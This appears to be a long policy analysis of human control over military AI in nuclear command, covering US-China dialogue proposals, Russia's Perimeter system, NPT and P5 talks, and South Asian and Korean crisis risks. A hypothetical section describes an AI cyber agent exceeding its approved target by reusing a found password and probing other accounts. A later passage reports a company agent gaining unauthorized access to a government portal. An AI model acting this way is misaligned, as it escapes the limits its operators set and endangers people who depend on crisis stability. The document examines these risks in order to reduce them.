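Shortly before the September summit, Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University addressed some of these gaps in Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*, each giving a national perspective. Both take part in a track 2 dialogue that Brookings and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy have convened since October 2019, according to Sisson's *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*. A Reuters article in The Straits Times, *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, summarized their recommendations and reported that the dialogue helps to inform official discussions, but that neither government had publicly endorsed the proposals.

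Sisson wants only humans to have the authority to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's NC3 or strategically important infrastructure. An autonomous system could malfunction, exceed its instructions or fall under someone else's control, and the victim might not be able to tell whether an attack was accidental or ordered. Jiang proposes explicit red lines that would bar AI from deciding by itself to use nuclear weapons and from autonomously attacking nuclear command systems. He would also protect civilian infrastructure such as energy, finance and healthcare.

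Sisson's rule and Jiang's red lines would still allow a human to order a cyberattack on NC3. For example, a president could order an AI agent to disable the rival's warning network. A ban on all such attacks would do more for crisis stability, but military planners in both countries probably want to keep the option, and neither side could easily check that the other had given it up.

The narrower rule would make accidents rarer, but it would also make the remaining ones harder to excuse. If both countries believed that machines never start such attacks, the victim of one would have more reason to conclude that its rival had ordered it.

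Jiang's second proposal is a shared definition of "meaningful human control". He worries that the two countries could use the same language to justify different levels of autonomy. For instance, both militaries could claim that a human had initiated a cyberattack, even if one required an officer to approve every network its agent entered and the other required approval only for the campaign and let the agent choose the networks.

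The track 2 participants have already faced this problem. Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* reports that the American and Chinese teams needed parallel glossaries, one by each side, to understand precisely what the other meant. Parallel glossaries can expose a disagreement that a common translation would hide. Jiang asks for something harder, because governments would have to agree on one meaning and then apply it to their own operations.

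Jiang's third proposal, a military hotline for AI incidents, addresses the speed of automated cyber exchanges. One country's defensive software might react to suspicious activity, and the other country might mistake this for an attack and retaliate before anyone understands what happened. A government could use the hotline to explain that an operation was accidental, unauthorized or still under investigation. Jiang specifies a line between the two militaries, whereas the September announcements leave open who will run the official channel.

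### A cyber agent in a nuclear network

A hypothetical case illustrates what the official channel would have to handle. An American military unit assigns an AI agent to map the computers of a Chinese logistics command, and an officer approves the target and methods. The agent finds a contractor's password that also opens a server that is outside the approved network and relays messages to a missile brigade. The agent begins testing which other accounts it can use. Chinese security software detects the activity and shuts down the server, cutting one of the brigade's links to headquarters. The brigade's commanders know only that an intruder has entered their network and that a link has failed.

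EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports Bessent's view that either side should be able to send prompt warnings about serious incidents involving its models. In this case, Washington would be responsible for warning China. But the American unit may not know that its agent has strayed, especially if the shutdown also cut off the agent's reports. Once the operators notice, they have to tell their superiors that a secret operation has gone wrong, and a senior official has to decide whether to tell China. The Treasury led the preparatory talks on the warning channel, while the National Security Council, the State Department, the Pentagon and other agencies share national security policy on AI. EconoTimes found no public statement about who would staff the channel or what should happen after an alert.

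China could call first, but its defenders may not know whose agent they have caught, and asking about this particular server would reveal how much it matters. It is also unclear who on the Chinese side should call. The Foreign Ministry's arms control department is formally responsible for AI, but the missile brigade belongs to the armed forces.

The American caller could use one of Jiang's three explanations, though none fits well. "Accidental" is only partly true because the United States meant to enter the neighbouring network, and a government that had deliberately attacked the brigade would also have good reason to call the intrusion an accident. "Unauthorized" raises the question of what the United States did authorize. "Under investigation" is safe to say but conveys almost nothing. A full account would mean admitting espionage to its target, which governments rarely do.

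China could check parts of the story. If the caller correctly gives the time of entry and the stolen account, Chinese technicians can confirm from their own logs that the caller knows about the agent. They can also see whether the activity stops after Washington claims to have shut it down. They cannot see who gave the order or be sure that no second copy remains. The United States could help them search for other copies by supplying a digital signature of the agent's code. This would be a convincing gesture because it would put other US operations at risk, since China could use the signature to find the same tool in every other network where the United States had placed it.

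The process would probably take much longer than the crisis allows. The experts in the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue warn that governments might have only minutes to decide whether the other side has attacked. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University doubts that China would respond quickly on any such line. In an article that Reuters cites, she writes that nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk to the United States until the top leadership has decided how to respond, which may take "days if not longer". Lower-ranking officers have little power to act alone, and Chinese officials refused American calls during the February 2023 balloon incident.

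A slow reply from China could be more dangerous than a slow reply from the United States. China's practice of storing warheads separately from missiles would usually give its leaders time to investigate the lost link. But if a Chinese agent strayed into an American warning network, and that network then reported incoming missiles, a US president might have less than half an hour to decide how to respond. A channel that takes a day to produce an answer could still prevent escalation in the first case but would be useless in the second.

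The two governments could shorten the process by agreeing on standard messages in advance and letting duty officers send and acknowledge them without political approval. Even with a bare acknowledgement, the caller would at least know that someone had received the warning. Jiang's proposed military line has an advantage here because military duty officers are closer to the networks and forces involved, although they are also less likely to be allowed to discuss those networks and forces.

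It is unclear whether the United States has broken any commitment in this case. It has kept its 2024 promise, and Bessent's Shenzhen formula probably does not apply to a reconnaissance mission. Under the rules Sisson and Jiang propose, the answer would depend on whether testing passwords counts as an attack. American officials would probably call it espionage. The brigade might be unable to tell espionage from an attack, since an intruder who wants to disable a network often begins by collecting its passwords.

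Such an agent could also come from a company. ChinaTechNews reports that in June 2026 an OpenAI agent gained unauthorized access to an Australian government portal. If a company's agent entered a Chinese military network, the company would first have to discover the intrusion and inform its own government. The government could then truthfully say that no official had ordered it, but China would have to decide whether to believe that.

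### Why both governments are cautious

China suspended official arms control talks in 2024 over disputes about Taiwan and trade, and the same disputes could interrupt the AI dialogue. On 16 November 2026, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, but Xi still met Trump. A large arms sale to Taiwan might lead China to suspend the dialogue. If China also suspended the incident channel, the two countries would lose it when they were most likely to mistake an accident for a deliberate act.

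Beijing also suspects that American concern about safety may be a way to hold China back. It argues that AI safety should not become a pretext for technological barriers, and sees many US controls as attempts to preserve American dominance. At the same time, it has a strong military interest in AI. In September, State Security Minister Chen Yixin wrote that AI had moved from a supporting role on the battlefield to a key one, citing AI-directed strikes in the US–Israeli war with Iran.

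Still, China has raised AI's nuclear risks for years. In a 2021 position paper, it listed strategic miscalculation and damage to the global strategic balance among the risks of military AI. Its disarmament ambassador, Shen Jian, repeated the warning about miscalculation at a UN meeting in Geneva in June 2026. But such general warnings reveal much less than an explanation of how China's own forces use AI would.

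The American reluctance has more to do with speed. Trump has said that "whoever wins AI wins" and warned that broad restraints could give China an advantage. At the APEC summit in Shenzhen, he said the United States opposed any "globalist" regulation of AI, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) contrasts this with Xi's call to keep AI under human control.

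Bessent has tried to separate the military understanding from this competition by arguing that a rule requiring a human in major operations has nothing to do with who leads in AI. Lonergan supports part of his case, arguing that the planned dialogue and channel would neither restrain innovation nor change the balance of AI power. However, the red lines that Sisson and Jiang propose would slow cyber agents down by making them wait for an officer's approval.

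Mistrust may be a bigger obstacle to the channel than the fear of falling behind. In the interview where he announced the Shenzhen understanding, Bessent also said that the American lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. An American official who received a Chinese call about a runaway agent would have to decide whether to trust it despite such suspicion. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

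## Russia and the talks among the five recognised nuclear powers

Of the five nuclear-weapon states that the NPT recognises (the P5), only Russia has made no clear public promise to keep nuclear decisions under human control. France, the United Kingdom and the United States made that promise together in 2022, and China and the United States made a narrower one in 2024. Russia meets the other four in the P5's own forum and at the NPT's review conferences. A three-way dialogue with China and the United States was also promised in November 2026. None of these settings has produced a public agreement on AI in nuclear forces.

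### The three-power paper of 2022

France, the United Kingdom and the United States promised to maintain human control of, and involvement in, all actions critical to informing and executing a decision to use nuclear weapons. They presented this as existing policy in a working paper for the NPT Review Conference of August 2022, five months after Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Any party to the treaty can circulate such a paper, and the conference does not have to adopt it.

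The promise is as broad as the one in the US Nuclear Posture Review of the same year, so it covers early warning. If French software detected a possible missile launch in satellite data, a French officer would have to be involved before the warning reached the president. But the paper does not define involvement, so France could claim to have kept its promise whether the officer examined the original images or merely forwarded the software's conclusion.

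In May 2024 Paul Dean, a US State Department official, publicly invited China and Russia to make a similar statement and suggested the P5 as a good setting for it. China agreed to its sentence with the United States six months later, but Russia has not done the same. Moscow would find it awkward to adopt wording written by three NATO members that are arming Ukraine.

### Russia's doctrine and the Perimeter system

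Vladimir Putin approved Russia's current nuclear doctrine in November 2024. It leaves the decision on nuclear use to the president and does not mention AI. Yet two of the situations in which it allows nuclear use depend heavily on data from machines. In one, Russia has reliable data that ballistic missiles are heading for its territory or that of its allies. In the other, an enemy has acted against state or military sites whose loss would disrupt Russia's nuclear response.

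The doctrine contains no test of reliability, so a president could accept a warning from an AI model and still comply with the doctrine. The second situation could arise from a cyberattack on a command network, even one that an AI agent started by mistake. Giving the president the decision is also not a promise that a machine will never make it, because a president could authorise an automatic response in advance. Russia has inherited the best-known system of this general kind.

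The Soviet Union put Perimeter into service in 1985. Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who worked on it, later described how it worked. The leadership would switch the system on during a crisis. Its instruments would then monitor Soviet soil for signs of nuclear explosions, such as tremors and radiation. If they detected any, the system would check its links to the General Staff. As long as those links worked, surviving commanders could give the launch order themselves and Perimeter would do nothing more. If the links had failed, the authority to launch would pass to a small crew in a deep bunker. The crew could fire command rockets, which carried radio transmitters instead of warheads and would broadcast the launch order to missiles across the country.

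The final decision therefore stayed with people, though they were very junior. Sergei Karakaev, who commands Russia's missile forces, confirmed in 2011 that Perimeter still existed and was on duty. Russia has not disclosed how far it has modernised Perimeter or whether the system uses AI.

Yarynich thought Perimeter made nuclear war less likely. A leader who trusts that retaliation will follow even after his death has less reason to launch on an uncertain warning, because he can switch the system on and wait. The argument has some force, since a launch on a false warning can't be undone. But the benefit depends on the instruments and on the crew's judgement. If a machine-learning model mistook an industrial explosion for a nuclear one while a technical fault had cut the links to headquarters, the crew would have to decide without being able to consult anyone. The Soviet Union also kept Perimeter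 secret, so the system did little to deter an American attack.

Russia could truthfully claim that humans decide in such a system. It would be harder to say whether the system meets the wording of the three-power paper, since Perimeter's instruments clearly inform the crew's decision. This may be one reason Russia has avoided a similar promise, but that is conjecture.

### What Russia and China want to discuss first

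Russia says much more about its complaints. On 8 May 2025, Russia and China issued a joint statement on strategic stability, which their ambassadors in Geneva circulated through the Conference on Disarmament's *Note Verbale dated 15 May 2025* (2025). One paragraph of this long text covers military AI. The two governments see a need for further cooperation on it, bilaterally and in specialized forums, "primarily" the UN-backed expert group on lethal autonomous weapons.

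That group deals with conventional weapons that select and attack targets on their own, so it is poorly suited to discussing warning satellites or software used to brief a president. The statement does not mention AI in nuclear command or human control over nuclear use, a principle China had affirmed with the United States only six months earlier. China either could not persuade Russia to repeat the principle or did not try.

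Most of the statement is about American weapons and alliances. Russia and China object to medium-range missiles near their borders and to nuclear sharing, in which allies without nuclear weapons help to deliver American ones. They also object to Golden Dome, a planned US missile-defence system. They fear that these programmes would work together, with precise strikes destroying most of their missiles and missile defences then stopping the weakened retaliation.

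AI could help with every stage of such an attack, from finding mobile launchers to directing the interceptors. Russia and China therefore have good reasons to put AI on the agenda, but only as part of a much larger discussion. They argue that efforts to reduce risk cannot last while some participants encroach on the core interests of others, and that preventing conflicts should take priority over "managing" them. A Western diplomat who proposed a hotline for AI failures would probably hear that NATO's expansion had to come first, even though a hotline is most useful when the underlying dispute is unlikely to be resolved soon.

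Russia and China restated their partnership at a summit in Beijing in May 2026. According to the Warsaw research centre OSW (2026), China backed freezing strategic weapons at the limits set by the expired New START treaty. The Asia Society reports that the two countries also pledged deeper cooperation on AI, including its military uses, and that Moscow hopes to run its flagship AI model on Chinese chips. Relying on those chips could give Beijing some influence over how Russia builds and tests military AI, if Beijing wanted to use that influence.

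Western governments are also relying more on their nuclear weapons. Perry World House notes that President Emmanuel Macron announced plans in March 2026 to enlarge France's arsenal and adopt a policy of "forward deterrence" to protect other European states. France presents this as a response to a more dangerous Europe, but Russia is likely to treat it as further proof of its complaint.

### Whether the P5 process has taken up AI

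The P5 process began in 2009, when Britain brought the other four governments to London to discuss disarmament and confidence-building. The five take turns coordinating it, and their diplomats and experts meet mostly in private. They work by consensus, so any one government can keep a subject out of a joint text. The best-known results are a glossary of nuclear terms and the leaders' statement that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought, issued on 3 January 2022, seven weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine.

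Accounts differ on whether AI is part of this process. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks from technology, and the Strategic Foresight Group, a think tank in Mumbai, wrote in the institute's *Framework for Responsible Use of AI in the Nuclear Domain* (2025) that the official dialogue did not cover the link between AI and nuclear weapons. But an expert roundtable discussed the subject in June 2024, and later reports mention closed consultations among the five.

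These accounts can all be right. Experts can discuss AI at a roundtable without putting it on their governments' agenda, and the consultations may have begun after the brief appeared in February 2025. The two organisations may also have had incomplete information about the official talks. They describe the P5 process as a dialogue between "experts and young scholars", which sounds more like the academic activities around it than meetings of diplomats.

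Most likely, AI had no regular place on the official agenda until at least early 2025, and any private exchanges since then have not produced a common position. Russia reportedly opposed language on AI in nuclear command at the 2026 NPT Review Conference, and it would probably not have done so if the five had already agreed on a text.

### A framework from the unofficial talks

The February 2025 brief came from the Normandy P5 Initiative, a series of unofficial talks that the Geneva Centre for Security Policy and the Strategic Foresight Group ran from January 2022 to December 2024. Experts from the five countries, including military officials and AI specialists, took part in four roundtables, and the organisers also consulted the five governments' disarmament ambassadors. The resulting framework outlines what official talks might cover.

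The Future of Life Institute and its partner ask that people not only control the launch itself but also assess the output of decision-support systems, and that any warning from a probabilistic AI model be compared with a second source. The five states would also keep an air gap between the launch command and the systems for warning and advice, so that no electronic connection links them, much as Borrie had advised in SIPRI's first volume. A hacked warning program could still mislead an officer, but it could not transmit an order itself.

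The framework would also prohibit cyberattacks on nuclear command systems and crisis communication channels. Unlike the rules that Sisson and Jiang propose, this ban would cover attacks that a president orders, which makes it harder for governments to accept.

On verification, the two organisations concede that it may be "utopian" to expect rivals to reveal their algorithms. They would begin instead with explainability, so that each country's own operators can understand what their software is doing. They also point out that governments may not have decided how they want to use AI in nuclear command, and that a government planning to invest heavily in it may deny the risks to reassure its public. Either could explain why a state says little about the subject.

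The brief warns that if both sides use AI to analyse threats faster, neither gains an advantage, and both may end up handing more decisions to software. It also finds that better reconnaissance threatens China most because its deterrent relies on mobile launchers, while the other four depend more on submarines. That seems to underrate Russia's concern, because Russia also has a large force of road-mobile missiles, and its statement with China shows that it takes the possibility of a disarming strike seriously.

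The brief's other suggestions range from adding AI terms to the P5 glossary to creating an intergovernmental agency for AI in NC3. Adding terms would be the easier first step, since the five have already written a glossary and new definitions would not limit their forces. The most prominent proposal is a declaration by all five leaders on human responsibility for nuclear decisions, including the systems that support them. Officials could negotiate it within the P5 process, or the leaders could issue a short statement first and leave the details to their governments.

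### AI at the 2026 NPT Review Conference

The NPT conference in New York, from 27 April to 22 May 2026, offered another chance to agree on human control. Sethi and Samudra (2026) report that proposals to keep humans in control of NC3 at first had unusually broad support. According to Elbahtimy's *One Day To Go*, the second revision of the draft final document called for the "full and effective maintenance at all times of human control" and for measures to reduce the risks of AI. The third revision reduced this to a phrase about discussing the "risks and benefits associated with emerging technologies".

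Tariq Rauf, a former official of the International Atomic Energy Agency, writes in InDepthNews that only Russia opposed the language on AI in nuclear command. This is one expert's account, but it is consistent with Russia's silence elsewhere. If it is accurate, China and the three Western powers did not object to including language on human control in an NPT document, and Russia's objection was enough to remove it because the conference adopts its final document by consensus.

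Rauf lists other contentious passages that also disappeared, including those on nuclear sharing, North Korea's weapons programmes and safety principles for Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant, which Russian forces occupy. But the statement that a nuclear war cannot be won moved from the preamble to the first operative paragraph, Elbahtimy notes. The nuclear-armed states had already endorsed it, and it did not require them to change any system.

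Even the shortened text was not adopted. The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, produced four drafts but decided not to put the last one forward for adoption, L'Orient Today reports. The dispute that ended the conference was not about AI; the Arms Control Association's *States Reaffirm Importance of Nonproliferation Treaty, But U.S.-Iran Dispute Blocks Consensus Outcome* (2026) attributes the failure mainly to references to Iran's nuclear programme, on which the United States insisted. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) similarly describes disagreements among a handful of states, including Iran and the United States.

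Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) partly blames the P5's unwillingness to talk seriously about disarmament for the failure of the review conference, the third in a row to end without an agreed outcome. Adopting the final draft would have made little difference on this issue, because it no longer contained the specific language on AI. The second revision may prove more useful, because it gives diplomats wording on human control that many governments had apparently been ready to accept.

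### The Shenzhen declaration

Six months later, Trump, Xi and Putin issued a four-point declaration. The official text in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) begins with UN reform, fuel supplies and criticism of the International Criminal Court. In the fourth point, the three leaders repeat the sentence on nuclear war from the P5 leaders' 2022 statement and promise "a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks" and on preventing the spread of nuclear weapons.

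The declaration commits the three governments to very little. It does not mention AI or specify the dialogue's date, its topics, which officials would attend, or what they should produce. Washington released its version as *U.S.-Russia-China Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (The White House, 2026). *Trump, Xi, Putin agree to peace declaration, pledge nuclear risk talks* (Ozimek, 2026) finds that the three governments' versions differ mainly in the order of the leaders and countries. The governments therefore agree on the wording, unlike Washington and Beijing in their separate accounts of the AI talks.

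Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen at a separate meeting without Putin. The three-way summit could have brought Russia into their understanding on human control through a short leaders' statement like the one the Future of Life Institute had proposed. Two of the three presidents had already accepted the principle of human control over the use of nuclear weapons. The published text does not show whether anyone suggested including that principle or whether Putin objected.

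One reason for optimism is that China could join a dialogue on risk without accepting a limit on its warheads. Beijing has consistently rejected three-way talks on reducing nuclear weapons because its arsenal is much smaller than those of the United States and Russia, but officials could discuss AI testing or human control without counting weapons. Foreign Minister Wang Yi promised further coordination at working level, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Xi also called for regular high-level meetings, open channels and early consultation on sensitive issues, according to Daily Pakistan, but the declaration includes none of these proposals.

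Perry World House argues more broadly that AI may be one of the more promising areas for nuclear cooperation. Armed forces take years to absorb new technology, so an agreement would not necessarily become obsolete within months. Commercial testing standards are also partly public, which would let governments refer to them without revealing secret programmes. These points make talks more practical, but they do not give Russia a reason to separate AI from its other demands.

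Putin encouraged a more dismissive reading by acknowledging that the declaration set no ambitious goals and saying that nobody would be forced to comply with it. Before the meeting, Daryl Kimball, who heads the Arms Control Association, had thought it might at best start a process leading to sustained talks, as reported in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin end historic summit* (2026). Afterwards he called the sentence on nuclear war "positive" but asked for action. Ronald Reagan used that sentence in 1984, and he and Mikhail Gorbachev endorsed it at their Geneva summit the following year. Years of negotiation then gave it some substance. The day after the 2026 summit, Russia's deputy foreign minister was already playing down the prospect of talks, so the dismissive reading is better supported for now.

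Jonathan Eyal of the Royal United Services Institute in London told The Korea Times that Putin had gained credibility while "the small powers suffer". European allies met in Berlin on the day of the summit to show support for Ukraine, and German Chancellor Friedrich Merz warned that "a Yalta format will not bring peace", referring to the 1945 conference where the victorious powers shaped postwar Europe. Putin rejected the comparison.

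Their anger was mainly about Ukraine, but the format also matters for AI. France and Britain have their own nuclear forces and helped write the broadest existing promise of human control, yet the dialogue announced in Shenzhen excludes them. A three-way agreement could cover only the decision to launch and leave out the warning systems that France and Britain also addressed in their 2022 paper. If the three powers did agree on human control, they could bring the text to the P5. France and Britain could sign it without changing their policy and use the negotiations to ask for the steps it leaves out.

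## India, Pakistan and North Korea

India, Pakistan and North Korea are not part of the P5 or of the dialogue that the three presidents promised in Shenzhen. Yet they and their neighbours have the least time to react to an attack, because India and Pakistan share a border and Seoul is only about 50 kilometres from North Korea. There are no known official talks on AI in nuclear forces between India and Pakistan or on the Korean peninsula.

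### The strike on Nur Khan

On 22 April 2025, gunmen killed 26 people at Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement. On 7 May, India struck nine sites that it linked to terrorism, and four days of fighting followed. According to the Stimson Center's *Four Days in May* (2025), the fighting included India's first use of cruise missiles against Pakistan and Pakistan's first use of conventionally armed ballistic missiles against India.

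The fighting peaked on the night of 9–10 May, when India attacked at least eleven sites. At about 2:30 a.m. Pakistani time, it hit the Nur Khan air base in Rawalpindi, next to the capital. The base shares a military cantonment with the Strategic Plans Division, which manages Pakistan's nuclear forces, though the division's offices are more than a kilometre away. Rumours spread that India had also hit a suspected nuclear storage site in the Kirana Hills. India denied this, and the Stimson Center found minimal evidence for it.

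*Unpacking the May 2025 India-Pakistan Crisis* (McClafferty, 2026) draws on interviews with 30 experts and former diplomats and officers from the two countries. A former Indian officer told McClafferty that India's choice of a target so close to a nuclear site was "in a sense a message" that it could reach anywhere in Pakistan. Others insisted that India had not meant to attack nuclear facilities. Pakistan could still have read the strike as a sign that India could destroy Pakistan's nuclear command, which McClafferty considers the crisis's most serious risk of inadvertent escalation.

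It is less clear that the strike was what alarmed Washington. The Arms Control Association's *Ceasefire Halts India, Pakistan Missile Exchange* cites a New York Times report that US officials became particularly concerned after the strike. But Vice President JD Vance had called Prime Minister Narendra Modi more than five hours before it to warn of a "dramatic escalation", so something else must have worried US officials first. The Stimson Center suggests they may have seen Pakistan preparing missiles or changing the readiness of its nuclear forces.

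### Thirty to forty-five seconds

In July 2025, Rana Sanaullah, an adviser to Pakistan's prime minister, said that Pakistan had only 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether the missile heading for Nur Khan was nuclear. He identified the missile as a BrahMos, a supersonic cruise missile that India developed with Russia. The Week's *Did BrahMos attack on Nur Khan set off nuclear alarms in Pakistan* (2025) took his words from a video on X. NDTV's *Had 30-45 Seconds To React* (2025) reported the same claim but did not independently confirm it. The essay *Missile-Induced Systemic Compression And Crisis Stability In South Asia* calls the figure unverified.

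The figure is physically plausible. A BrahMos flies at nearly three times the speed of sound, or roughly a kilometre per second, so it covers 30 to 45 kilometres in 30 to 45 seconds. A radar could easily miss a low-flying missile until it was that close. If Pakistan had tracked the missile from 450 kilometres away, close to the maximum range of the air-launched version, its officers would have had seven or eight minutes.

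They also had to judge where the missile was going. From 30 kilometres away, two points a kilometre apart are separated by only about two degrees, so until the last moments a missile aimed at the air base would have looked much like one aimed at the Strategic Plans Division.

However, Pakistan did not have to decide on a response before the missile landed. A single cruise missile cannot destroy an arsenal spread over many sites, so its leaders could wait to see what exploded. The 30 to 45 seconds would be a deadline only if they feared the missile would kill them or cut them off from their forces.

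Zahir Kazmi, a retired brigadier who advises the Strategic Plans Division on arms control, is more pessimistic. He argues in *Crisis by Confusion*, an article for Pakistan's Center for International Strategic Studies, that such a missile might call for an immediate nuclear response to protect Pakistan's retaliatory forces. He has an interest in stressing this danger, because Pakistan wants India to fear crossing its nuclear threshold. The crisis only partly supports his argument. Both sides made fewer open nuclear threats than in many earlier crises, and McClafferty concludes that neither saw much reason to use nuclear weapons first. But she also finds that this confidence encouraged bolder conventional attacks. One of her interviewees predicted that the next confrontation "will not start from zero" but from the level reached on 10 May.

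### What AI changed

The evidence that AI guided the missiles is weak. Su and colleagues write that the BrahMos missiles India launched had AI-based guidance and target recognition, but they cite only Kazmi's article. Kazmi writes that such upgrades are "reportedly being explored", although in his conclusion he refers to the missile's "AI-enhanced guidance" as if it were established. The EurAsian Times describes a missile that finds its target after launch without further instructions, but does not mention AI. Missiles with a programmed route and a radar in the nose have been able to do this for decades.

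The evidence that AI was used elsewhere in the campaign is stronger. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *AI Steered Planning and Targeting in Operation Sindoor, Army Says* reports that the Indian Army said AI aided its planning and targeting. In Rediff's *BrahMos led strike, Akashteer guarded skies in Op Sindoor* (2025), the head of India's defence research agency credits the Akashteer air-defence system with a central role. Kazmi describes Akashteer as AI-enabled. Deepfakes also circulated during the fighting, including clips of Indian officials apologizing to Pakistan and of Pakistani leaders conceding defeat.

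Without any AI, the warning would have been just as short, because the missile would have flown at the same speed over the same distance. Pakistani radar would also have been no better at identifying its warhead. India classifies the BrahMos as conventional, but Kazmi argues that a compact nuclear warhead would fit its payload of 200 to 300 kilograms. He also says that at least 42 of the Sukhoi fighters adapted to carry it belong to the command responsible for India's nuclear forces. India launched most of its BrahMos missiles from Sukhoi fighters, though it is not publicly known whether any of those fighters came from that command.

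Humans also appear to have decided to strike so close to Pakistan's nuclear headquarters. Air Marshal A. K. Bharti, India's director-general of air operations, said afterwards that India had wanted to strike "where it would hurt". A promise to keep humans in control of nuclear decisions would not have prevented any of this.

AI may matter more in how the two countries prepare for the next crisis. Su and colleagues think the short decision time gives Pakistan a significant incentive to use AI to speed up its nuclear-related responses. Software might detect a missile sooner and identify its type, though not its warhead. India is putting its Agni ballistic missiles in sealed canisters, which let it keep warheads mounted on mobile launchers. It has also reportedly negotiated with Russia for long-range early-warning radars. If India moves towards launch on warning, an error in its warning software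 would become much more dangerous.

### What the two governments have said about AI

Pakistan has the clearer public position. It endorsed the document issued at the 2024 summit on military AI in Seoul, which calls for human control and involvement in decisions on nuclear use. Kazmi also wants rules for the systems around those decisions. He proposes that both countries require human oversight of AI that selects or changes targets, test such systems against deliberate attacks, and tell each other about malfunctions that could affect a crisis. If the governments will not negotiate, he suggests preparing the options in track 2 meetings.

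India did not endorse the Seoul document and has made no official commitment on AI and nuclear weapons. In a 2003 statement, it gave sole authority over nuclear use to a political council chaired by the prime minister. The statement leaves the decision with people but does not address the software that might advise them. In 2025 India told UN talks on autonomous weapons that human judgement and oversight were essential, but those talks do not cover nuclear command. Saalman finds that academics and retired officers lead the Indian debate on the subject.

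One of those retired officers, Prakash Menon, argued in the Indian news outlet ThePrint in 2023 that India should declare that it will not use AI to launch nuclear weapons autonomously. India could do this without negotiating with Pakistan or joining a text that other countries wrote. But Pakistan would probably be as sceptical of this declaration as it is of India's promise not to use nuclear weapons first, which is also unilateral. Kazmi calls that promise a "performative veil" and recalls that India's defence minister hinted in 2019 that keeping it would depend on circumstances.

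### The existing agreements

India and Pakistan already have several agreements intended to prevent a nuclear accident or misunderstanding.

| Agreement | How it works | Record in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attack on nuclear facilities (1988) | Each side promises not to attack the other's nuclear facilities and sends a list of their locations every 1 January | The two sides exchanged lists in January; no attack on a nuclear facility has been confirmed |
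| Notice of ballistic missile tests (2005) | Each side gives at least three days' notice before a five-day launch window | It did not apply to missiles fired in combat; the public record on test notices is incomplete |
| Nuclear weapon accidents (2007) | Each side immediately reports an accident that could spread fallout or start a nuclear war | No publicly known use |
| Hotlines | Separate lines link the heads of military operations and the foreign secretaries | The military line carried the ceasefire agreement on 10 May |

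The agreements held up reasonably well in 2025, partly because they cover so little. The non-attack agreement protects reactors, fuel plants and stores of nuclear material, but not command centres. India could therefore have bombed the offices of Pakistan's Strategic Plans Division without clearly violating the agreement. The rule on giving notice of missile tests excludes cruise missiles such as the BrahMos. According to Kazmi, Pakistan offered to include them and India refused.

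The military hotline helped once both sides were ready to stop, but it had not prevented four days of escalation. McClafferty also credits outside mediators, especially the United States, and each government's ability to claim victory at home.

### Adding AI to the accident agreement

The 2007 accident agreement is the most natural place for a clause on AI. The clause would have to cover accidents like the one on 9 March 2022, when an Indian BrahMos missile crashed about 124 kilometres inside Pakistan. India publicly acknowledged the launch two days later, blamed a technical malfunction and human error, and dismissed three officers. Pakistan did not retaliate. Because India classifies the missile as conventional, it could argue that the 2007 agreement did not apply, since it covers nuclear weapons.

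A new duty for India and Pakistan to report at once when an AI system launches or redirects a nuclear-capable missile without a valid human order could delay the warning it was meant to speed up, because it would depend on the type of missile and the cause of the fault. India would deny that the BrahMos is nuclear-capable, and in the first minutes its officers might be unable to tell whether the fault lay with AI, ordinary software or a person.

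A better clause would cover any missile or armed drone that crosses the border unintentionally, whatever it carries and whatever caused the error. It would therefore apply to AI failures without mentioning AI. Duty officers could use the military hotline to report the launch time, the likely point of impact and whether other weapons might be affected. The call would probably come after the missile had landed, but could still come before Pakistan or India retaliated.

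It would not have helped at Nur Khan, because India attacked the base on purpose. During a war, Pakistan would also have little reason to believe an Indian claim that one missile among many was a mistake. A duty to report false alarms would be even harder to agree on, since each side would be telling its rival how to fool its warning system.

A simpler option is to use the non-attack agreement. Its annual lists already contain locations, so each military could program its targeting software to reject them. This would require no new treaty text, but neither side could check the other's software, and the rule would protect only listed sites. Adding command centres to the lists would address the Nur Khan problem, but India would have to give up a threat that some of its former officers regard as useful.

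Even a modest amendment looks unlikely in the near future. The day after the Pahalgam attack, India suspended the Indus Waters Treaty, a 1960 river-sharing agreement that had survived earlier crises.

### North Korea and its neighbours

In September 2022, North Korea's parliament adopted a law on nuclear policy that gives Kim Jong Un sole command of its nuclear forces. The law allows North Korea to use nuclear weapons if it judges that an attack on its leadership or nuclear forces, even a non-nuclear attack, is imminent. If an enemy attack endangers the command system, the law requires a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" under a plan made in advance.

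"Automatically" could refer to officers following standing orders rather than a computer launching the missiles, and there is no public evidence that North Korea has automated the plan. But the North Korean law's trigger is vague. It requires only that an attack put the command system in danger, whereas the Soviet Perimeter system required signs of a nuclear explosion.

South Korea's military plans make that trigger especially dangerous. Its Kill Chain strategy calls for strikes on North Korean missiles before launch, and a separate retaliation plan targets the leadership and command centres. Japan decided in December 2022 to acquire long-range counterstrike missiles, which could also reach command posts. Su and colleagues warn that AI may give states without nuclear weapons new ways to disrupt an opponent's NC3, for example by finding targets or weaknesses in a network.

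South Korea hopes that the threat to Kim's command will deter him, while Kim's law is meant to convince South Korea that killing him would not prevent retaliation. In a crisis, South Korea might cut a communications link to stop a launch, but trigger the launch that the law prescribes. A cyber tool that damaged the link by mistake could have the same effect.

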